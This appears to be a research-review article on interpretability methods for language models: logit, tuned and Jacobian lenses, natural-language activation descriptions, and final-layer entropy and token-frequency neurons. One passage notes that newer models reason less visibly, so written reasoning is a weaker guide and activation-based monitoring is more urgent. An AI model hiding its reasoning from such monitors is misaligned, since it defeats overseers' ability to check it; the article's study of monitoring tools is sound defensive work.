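One of the Anthropic team's prompts requires Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out that a description refers to Mars before it can give the planet's colour, red. The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onward, while "Mars" appears only at lower ranks in some layers. The logit lens shows both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but before the 58% point it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Similarly, when the model silently calculates $3^2 - 2$, the logit lens shows "nine" and then "seven", while in the tuned lens other tokens displace "nine".

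This happens because the lens is trained only to match the model's final prediction. If a vector contains a sign of Mars but the output will be "red", showing "Mars" would increase the loss. The further training reduces the loss, the less likely the lens is to show anything that doesn't appear in the output.

An early "red" is not good evidence that the model has already found the answer, either, because according to the Anthropic team, the tuned lens seems to detect what kind of token is coming and then show the most likely one of that kind. Something similar may have happened in the multiple-choice experiments of Gupta and colleagues. On a sentiment task, the top readout from Pythia-6.9B was on average "positive" until the last layer. They describe this as the model's default answer, but it could equally be the lens's default once it has detected that a sentiment label comes next.

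The Anthropic team then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the intermediate concept. The concept was always a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and they counted it as found if it ranked high enough at any layer. The tuned lens found fewer of these concepts than the logit lens, and almost none in the word-association and poetry sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. Yet it predicted the model's output better than the other lenses at every depth. Accuracy at next-token prediction, the measure on which the tuned lens does so well in GPT-2 small, is therefore a poor guide to whether a lens reveals intermediate steps.

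In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used the tuned lens to track how five models arrived at answers to multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. The probability of the eventual answer rose abruptly at similar layers whether that answer was right or wrong. They conclude that uncertainty has little effect on the layer at which a model settles on its answer.

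Because the same lens is used for right and wrong answers, its faults are unlikely to create a difference between them, but they could hide one. If the lens predicts the final answer early, whether or not that answer is right, the two curves will look more alike than the underlying computations are. Wrong answers still tended to settle later in 97% of the combinations of model and dataset, but the difference was small, with most correlations below 0.3.

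A lens readout can carry information about a concept that doesn't appear among its top tokens. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. For each layer, they recorded only the tuned lens's logits for the two leading answers, essentially "yes" and "no". Classifiers trained on these logits could recover much of what the full vectors contained about properties the question hadn't mentioned, such as the object's material. However, extracting this information takes a trained classifier, and finding it doesn't show that the model uses it.

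Barez and colleagues describe both lenses as mainly ways of estimating the next token. The logit lens at least has no training that pushes it towards the answer, but it too can miss intermediate steps. In an example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a model had to think of a sport without naming it. At layer 42, in the middle of the network, the logit lens gave only punctuation fragments, each with a probability of about 0.001. The Jacobian lens, which estimates how a vector affects what the model might write later, gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54 from the same vector.

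## Reading middle layers with the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic study that found these faults in the tuned lens, also introduced the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is meant to find concepts that a model holds in its middle layers and could put into words, even if it is not about to say them. The logit lens skips the layers after the one being read, and the tuned lens is trained to predict their result. The Jacobian lens measures how those layers respond to a small change in their input.

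### Averaging the effect of a small change

Suppose a researcher slightly alters the residual-stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones. If the change is small enough, its effect is approximately linear, so a matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian, describes it. The lens uses the average of these matrices over many prompts and pairs of positions:

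$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read a vector, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the usual normalisation and unembedding:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The Anthropic team averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, although ten were enough to beat the other two lenses.

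Query Lens, the method for reading early SAE features, also uses derivatives of the later layers, but only for one text. Such a derivative mixes a direction's general effect on the model's output with effects specific to that text. For example, strengthening a direction might make "spider" more likely in many contexts, but make "eight" more likely only when the text contains a question about legs. Averaging over many contexts would keep most of the effect on "spider" and little of the effect on "eight".

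Including later positions matters because a model may use a concept well before it outputs the word. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda attributes most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to this choice, since versions limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

For the prompt about the colour of Mars, the Jacobian lens gave "color" first, then "Mars" in later layers, and finally "red". Neither of the other lenses gave all three.

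### Where the readouts become meaningful

In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of depth, it often gives words for concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the next token. After that, it mainly gives the next token. The Anthropic team calls the middle range a workspace, after a theory of the brain in which selected information becomes available to many processes at once. The lens could work well even if this analogy does not hold.

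Several measurements change at about the same depths. In the early layers, the lens's scores for vocabulary tokens look close to random. Around 38% of the way through the model, a few tokens begin to stand out, and the top token is more likely to stay the same from one position to the next. In the last few layers, the top token becomes less likely to persist, and the readouts match the next token much more often. But all these measurements come from the lens, so a fault in the lens could create the apparent boundaries.

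The team therefore ran a test that does not depend on the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. They did this for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the resulting vector $h_\alpha$ lay along the line from the vector for pure B ($h_0$) to the vector for pure A ($h_1$):

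$$\text{share} = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)\cdot(h_1 - h_0)}{\lVert h_1 - h_0\rVert^2}$$

If a layer preserved a blend containing 30% of country A, the share would be 0.3. In early layers, the share roughly followed the blend. From around layer 38 (out of 100), it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of $\alpha$. Even when the blend was most ambiguous, the vectors for individual sentences mostly represented one country or the other.

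This is evidence that the model itself changes at about the depth where the readouts become meaningful. The boundary is approximate, because most of the sharpening took place between layers 21 and 42. Any signal that passes through many nonlinear layers might also sharpen somewhat. The test used only country names, and it cannot rule out that earlier layers contain concepts a model could name.

The team acknowledges that the early layers may seem empty because of the lens, since an average linear map may miss what layers so far from the output contain. Kaplan and colleagues' work on split words gives this possibility some support. They found that vectors from layers 5–7 of the 32-layer Llama2-7B often let the model write out the original word. That was a different model, and the word came from the input instead of being inferred, but the result shows that a vector from the first quarter of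 a network can contain a word the model is able to output.

An arithmetic problem offers a more direct check of the lens in the middle layers. As Claude Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end. The team then made a vector for each number by averaging activations over many prompts, and used these vectors to replace one intermediate result at a time. Replacing 21 changed the answer at around layer 71, replacing 42 changed it at around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Since these vectors did not come from the lens, the agreement is good evidence that the lens showed the steps at the right depths.

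### Whether the model uses the concepts

The Jacobian lens found more of the known intermediate concepts than the other two lenses did on all six sets of prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words.

To test whether the model uses the concepts a lens finds, the Anthropic team also intervened on the directions each lens assigns to tokens. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's predictions about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses.

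They then exchanged one concept for another. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider". Let $V$ contain the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and let $c = V^{+}h$ be the vector's coordinates along them, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. If $\sigma$ exchanges the two coordinates, the new vector is

$$h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

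For instance, if the coordinates are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the swap makes them 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Swapping these two concepts changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the answer implied by the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the other lenses' directions worked less often in all three models.

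In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8". This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. One objection is that the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer, but then both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

The team also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each vector into a part made from up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance but had most of the effect on the answer.

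| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| The lens's own token directions | 60% |
| The lens part of the separate vectors | 61% |
| The remainder of those vectors | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The last two rows suggest that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to recreate the lens part. The experiment strengthens the case for the lens because the concept vectors did not come from lens readouts, though the experiment still used the lens to split them into the two parts.

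A concept can also appear in the readout without affecting the task. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in an unnamed language, such as Spanish, and swapped the lens direction for that language with another language's. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the readouts for both tasks. A readout alone therefore cannot show that a model is relying on a concept, and researchers still have to test this by intervention.

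The same swap also works better for some concepts than for others. The team replaced the subject of a prompt and tested whether answers to different questions about it changed correctly. At normal strength, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, including 42 of 48 for countries but none of 48 for numbers. Swaps failed more often when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. The model may handle small numbers differently, or its representation of them may not match the directions for number tokens.

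### What the lens leaves out

The lens has one direction for each vocabulary token, so it has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and "photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot". The Anthropic team found that both readouts and swaps became much less successful as the intermediate concept grew longer.

They tried to fix this with a "template lens", which derives a direction for a longer word from average activations just before the model would output it. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But it sometimes showed the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and researchers must choose its vocabulary in advance.

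Even for single-token concepts, a list of words does not show how the words are related. A reader cannot tell from a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" whether the model has connected the number to the animal. The team also could not interpret some readouts.

The lens describes only a small part of each vector. In the middle layers, about 25 lens directions are typically active at once. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, points out that this figure is not the share of the vector's dimensions or information that the lens covers. Variance measures how much the activations differ, and a small difference can greatly affect the answer, as the experiment with the separate vectors showed. Much of the rest of the vector seems to concern syntax and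 other details of the text.

### Replications on other models

Anthropic asked Nanda to review an advance draft of the study. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers, using a lens computed from 25 passages. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the core claims replicated, but the individual results vary.

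| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing the item the model reports thinking of | Weak but positive effect |
| Dividing the layers into distinct ranges | Similar pattern, but less clean, with four or five ranges |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated for both readouts and interventions |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
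| Word associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The two-step questions are the main test of whether the model uses an intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. For example, if the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are closely related, swapping France for another country might change the answer directly. This is plausible, so the Qwen results do not confirm this part of the original finding. He also suggests that the failures on poetry and arithmetic may come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model.

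*J-Space* adds an example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" appeared in the Jacobian lens at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22–24. In the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. This matches the original claim that the Jacobian lens shows intermediate concepts at earlier layers than the logit lens does, but the example uses a single prompt and no intervention.

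An amateur experiment on GPT-2 small had more negative results. On 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's was never worse than 43. Computing the Jacobian lens from 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. Ignoring the first 32 tokens of each passage improved its average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

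This result is consistent with the Anthropic study, where the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token. As the Mars example illustrates, a lens scores worse on this measure when it shows intermediate concepts.

The experimenter's second measure, predicting tokens one to five positions ahead, is harder to dismiss because the Jacobian lens is built partly from effects on later positions and might reasonably have had an advantage. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the lens was also worse on this measure, by 8 to 9 nats. A gap of 8 nats means it typically gave the right token about 3,000 times less probability. In GPT-2 Medium, the gap widened from 5.0 nats one position ahead to 7.3 nats five positions ahead.

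Still, the next few words of ordinary text are often function words and punctuation, which reveal little about the concepts a model is using. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The results show that the Jacobian lens is not a better predictor of upcoming text in these small models. But the experiment did not look for known intermediate concepts or intervene on the lens's directions, so whether the lens finds useful intermediate concepts in these models remains untested. The Anthropic team says it does not know how the middle-layer structure depends on model size.

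Evidence from the Claude models, including several causal tests, supports the claim that middle layers contain intermediate concepts that a lens can read and researchers can change. Support from other models is narrower, though the Qwen replication confirms the claim for some tasks. Nobody has yet shown that the Jacobian lens is the best choice for every model.

### Describing activations in full sentences

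Some of the limits of single-token readouts disappear if a language model can describe an activation in its own words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models to do this. The first receives an activation $h$ from a middle-to-late layer and writes a description $z$. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error

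$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $R(z)$ is the second model's reconstruction. The versions they evaluated explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The loss rewards any text that helps the second model rebuild the activation, whether or not the text is true, so the 60–80% figure is not the share of true statements in a description. Because the two models train together, they could come to use details that are false or that only they can decode. To keep the descriptions readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of ordinary text and then penalised large departures from this starting point.

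The descriptions contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and check their conclusions by other means.

In one such check, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". But the steering succeeded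 only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. The description therefore reflected something that affects the rhyme, but not precisely enough to control it.

The Anthropic team compared these descriptions with the Jacobian lens by giving each to an automated investigator, which had to judge 18 claims about six transcripts from Opus 4.6. The investigator did about as well with the lens as with the descriptions on four transcripts, and worse on two. In one of those two, the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model had already taken the user for a Russian speaker early in the message, but the lens showed nothing specifically Russian at that point. But the comparison is biased towards the descriptions, because the researchers had used them to establish the correct answers.

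Anthropic now has a practical reason to develop both kinds of tool. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning is a less dependable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly. Lindsey also reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

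## What the final layers do

The model's prediction is easiest to read in the final layers, where few or no layers remain for a lens to skip and all the lenses converge on the model's output. But a lens there mostly shows the next token. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence that contained the word "crookedly". At the token "ook", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers, then switched in the final layers to "edly", the rest of the word.

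A correct readout at the end also doesn't show which components produced it. To estimate a component's direct effect on the logits, researchers often divide its output by the normalisation scale from the intact run and multiply by the unembedding matrix, a method called direct logit attribution. But the component also helps to set that scale. If $r$ is the final vector and $c$ is the component's output, the true direct effect on the logits is

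$$W_U\,\text{Norm}(r) - W_U\,\text{Norm}(r-c)$$

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the attribution for every attention head in GPT-2 Small with the head's true direct effect. The error averaged 49% of the size of the true effect. Even an exact attribution would leave out a head's influence on later components.

### A sharp turn near the output

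The residual stream often changes direction more in the last layer than in the layers before it. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured the change at layer $\ell$ as

$$\Psi_\ell = \frac{1-\cos(h_{\ell-1},h_\ell)}{2}$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ and $h_\ell$ are the vectors before and after the layer. The result is 0 if the direction stays the same and 0.5 if the vector turns by a right angle. Most middle layers score below 0.1. Shibata and colleagues then took the increase from the second-to-last layer to the last and multiplied it by 100. In seven of eight open models, from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen families, this jump was between 4.6 and 22.2. In the eighth it was only 0.48, because most of the jump came one layer earlier.

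The jump grows during training. In Pythia-12B it rose from 1.1 a fifth of the way through training to 10.0 at the end, and in OLMo-7B from 4.9 to 10.3. Shibata and colleagues suspect that models rely too much on the last layer and too little on the middle ones. When they trained Llama-style models of three sizes, up to 3.4 billion parameters, with a penalty on such jumps, performance on standard tasks improved, so a large jump isn't necessary for good predictions. But the angle doesn't measure how much a layer computes, since a layer could turn the vector a long way just by converting existing information into the output's format.

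Some researchers who study meaning avoid the last block. Busigin and Pinter, for example, compared split and intact words at the second-to-last layer. The published formula for the Jacobian lens uses derivatives of the final vector, but *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a Hugging Face page, matched a published lens only by stopping one block earlier, at layer 30 of 32 (counted from 0). Earlier attempts that used the final vector and had other errors also gave plausible readouts. Stopping early is not a universal rule. Anthropic's software lets users set the target layer, and another Hugging Face page, *jacobian lens*, lists ready-made lenses with the setting −1, which by the usual programming convention means the last layer.

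### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last MLP have unusually large output weights but barely affect any particular token's logit. Training normally penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found that changing the activations of these neurons, which they called entropy neurons, alters the entropy of the prediction. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it is confident. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later showed how these neurons affect the output.

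The unembedding matrix nearly ignores some directions in the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional stream, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into them. This increases the length of the residual vector without directly favouring any token. The final normalisation then divides the whole vector by a larger number, which shrinks the differences between logits.

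Suppose, in a simplified example, that the stream is $(4, 3, 0)$, where the first coordinate is for token A and the second is for token B. Normalisation divides the stream by its length, and the unembedding multiplies the first two coordinates by 10 and the third by 0.

| | Stream | Length | Logits for A and B | Probabilities of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron inactive | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 8.0 and 6.0 | 88% and 12% |
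| Neuron active | (4, 3, 12) | 13 | 3.1 and 2.3 | 68% and 32% |

Token A is still the most likely token, but the model gives it a lower probability. The effect is like raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss. They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation scale held at its original value. The share of the effect that depends on rescaling is

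$$1 - \frac{\text{change in loss with the scale held fixed}}{\text{change in loss}}$$

If an ablation changes the loss by 0.010 normally and by 0.002 with the scale fixed, 80% of its effect depends on the scale changing. Fixing the scale made little difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it removed much of the effect of the six selected entropy neurons.

The table shows where they found these neurons, along with a second type, token-frequency neurons.

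| Model | Share of entropy neurons' effect due to rescaling | Token-frequency neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | About 80% | Found |
| GPT-2 Medium | Similar pattern, no figure given | Not reported |
| LLaMA2 7B | About 80% | Not reported |
| Phi-2 | About 80% | Not reported |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B | About 30–40% | Found |
| Gemma 2B | About 30–40% | Not reported |

Researchers have found entropy neurons in five model families. The claim that these neurons work mainly through normalisation holds for fewer models, because in Pythia and Gemma most of their effect remains when the normalisation scale is fixed. Dropout may explain some of the variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M and found that the unembedding matrix of the one trained with dropout came closer to ignoring its weakest directions. They didn't test whether that version also had stronger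 entropy neurons.

Baroni and colleagues tested this mechanism independently by replacing the variable normalisation scale in GPT-2 models with constants and fine-tuning the models to adjust. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the modified version. This result is expected under the mechanism, since a last-layer neuron that writes into ignored directions can affect the output only through the normalisation scale.

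The altered GPT-2 Medium was also more confident than the original, with average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Losing the entropy neurons' effect could contribute to the change, but Baroni and colleagues think the change is too large for that to be the only cause.

### When the neurons reduce confidence

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, neuron 2378 in layer 11 (the last layer, counting from 0), slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right but prevents very large losses when a confident prediction is wrong. In one passage, the model gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", as in "mesotherapy", but the text continued differently. The neuron was active at that point and reduced the loss.

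Repeated text also activates the neuron. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which the model can predict with high confidence using its induction heads. During the copy, they capped the neuron's activation at its average over the original passage. Entropy fell by up to 70%, so the model became even more confident. With shorter repeated phrases in ordinary web text, entropy fell by up to 20%.

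The neuron's activity depends on induction heads. Making head 5.1 attend only to the first token, as many heads do when inactive, reduced the neuron's activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average output during repetition reduced the activation only to about 8, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to a general sign that text is repeating, and much less to which token comes next. The connection is probably indirect, because the largest direct contributions to the neuron's input came from later MLPs and another attention head.

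### Token-frequency neurons

When a model is very uncertain about the next token, a reasonable fallback is to predict tokens in proportion to how common they are. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia-410M's predictions tended to be closer to overall token frequencies when the model was less confident. They then looked for last-layer neurons that contribute to this pattern.

If $p_i$ is the frequency of token $i$ in the training text, the token-frequency direction assigns it the value

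$$v_i = \log p_i - \text{average of } \log p$$

The vector $v$ has high values for common tokens and low values for rare ones. A neuron that adds a positive multiple of $v$ to the logits therefore shifts probability towards common tokens, while a negative multiple shifts it towards rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron with and without holding the logits fixed along $v$. For some neurons, holding them fixed removed a substantial part of the ablation's effect on the loss, about 60% in the clearest cases in Pythia-1B and GPT-2 Small.

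Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia-410M moves predictions closer to token frequencies, but does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies, so the neuron corrects for this. Describing the neuron only by the tokens it promotes could therefore suggest the wrong role.

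There is less evidence for token-frequency neurons than for entropy neurons, because it comes from one study of three models in two families. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so the study used token frequencies from a substitute collection of web pages for that model. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons changed the distance between the model's predictions and the token frequencies more than the token-frequency neurons did.

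### Confidence after post-training

Developers usually train a base model further to follow instructions, and this post-training often makes it overconfident. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether changes in entropy neurons could be responsible. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and selected the ten with the least direct influence on particular tokens.

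| Base model | Compared with | Entropy neurons in common |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Instruction-tuned version | 9 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned version | 8 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Version with supervised fine-tuning only | 10 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | Instruction-tuned version | 9 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | Version with supervised fine-tuning only | 8 of 10 |

The shared neurons also had very similar weight measurements before and after post-training. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. Their results do rule out the explanation that post-training replaces these neurons with a different set. But they compared only weights, and the same neurons could be more or less active after post-training if their inputs from earlier layers changed.

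Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 Medium on ordinary text without changing its normalisation. The copy had the same three strongest entropy neurons as the original, but ablating them had a much smaller effect. They attribute this difference to their fine-tuning settings, and they did not use instruction tuning. Still, the result shows that overlap in weights doesn't guarantee that the neurons affect confidence equally. Researchers could test whether post-training changes the neurons' effect on confidence by ablating them in base and post-trained models and comparing the changes in entropy.

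### The last MLP of GPT-2 Small

Balogh tried to explain a final layer more fully by sorting the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP. He named 27 of them and described the layer as an "exception handler" that corrects the prediction when the text is hard to predict. The remaining 3,040 or so neurons make adjustments that he could not interpret individually.

Seven of the 27 neurons are "consensus" neurons, each active on most tokens and associated with some feature of ordinary text, such as the continuation of a clause. The other 20 form three groups. Balogh studied them mainly on the 11.3% of tokens where one of them, neuron 2123, is strongly active. He then set each group to zero and measured the change in perplexity over all tokens.

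| Group | Neurons | Proposed role | Share of the MLP's output size when neuron 2123 is strongly active | Change in perplexity when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Shift predictions towards words such as "the" | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates and repair split words | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |
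| All three groups | 20 | | | +2.1% |

The ablations support a modest role for the differentiators, but it is hard to tell how unusual the effects of ablating them are without results for random groups of the same size. Neuron 2123 does not control the process, since setting it to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%. Balogh accepts this and describes his account as a summary of activation patterns, not a causal program.

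Four of the 20 neurons are among the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied in this model. Neurons 2123 and 2910 belong to the core, and neurons 584 and 2378 to the differentiators. This overlap casts doubt on some of the proposed roles. Entropy neurons write mostly into directions that the unembedding ignores, so the tokens they appear to promote are weak evidence of what they do. Neuron 2378 flattens the whole prediction instead of picking out wrong candidates. The overlap may also help explain why the core has such a large output but so little effect on perplexity, since hedging increases some losses and reduces others, and these changes can cancel in an average.

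Balogh also measured how the whole MLP changes the probability of the correct next token. The MLP raised that probability by an average of 0.187 when none of the consensus neurons were active and by 0.014 when four were, but lowered it by 0.020 when all seven were. Five or more were active on 89% of tokens, and he concludes that the MLP hurts prediction in those cases.

Average probability doesn't support that conclusion, because models are trained on log probability, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a layer changes the correct token's probability from 0.90 to 0.80 in one case and from 0.01 to 0.05 in another. The average probability falls from 0.455 to 0.425, but the average loss improves from 2.36 to 1.61 nats. Even with all seven consensus neurons active, the MLP moved 7,674 correct tokens into first place and displaced only 3,530. Balogh suggests skipping the MLP for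 such tokens but has not measured the effect on perplexity.

He also argues that the layer doesn't store facts. For 20 factual prompts, he used the method of Dai and colleagues to choose 20 supposed knowledge neurons in this layer, then set them to zero. If those neurons stored the facts, the probability of the right answer should have fallen, but it rose by 8 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that those neurons don't store facts, but it has little bearing on ROME, which edits much earlier layers.

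Balogh's claim that this organisation exists only in the last layer is weaker. He searched all 12 layers for neurons that are active on the same tokens. He measured the overlap between two neurons by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. The highest overlap outside the last layer was 0.384, while the core neurons he had already identified in the last layer reached 0.998. But the automatic search found a maximum of only 0.123 in the last layer, so it missed the overlap among those core neurons and could have missed similar groups in other layers.

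An untrained GPT-2 reached only 0.53 for the core neurons, which suggests that training produces their close coordination. Balogh predicts a similar organisation in the final MLPs of GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large but has tested neither. The evidence for the exception-handler account therefore comes from one small model, whereas researchers have found entropy neurons in several model families.
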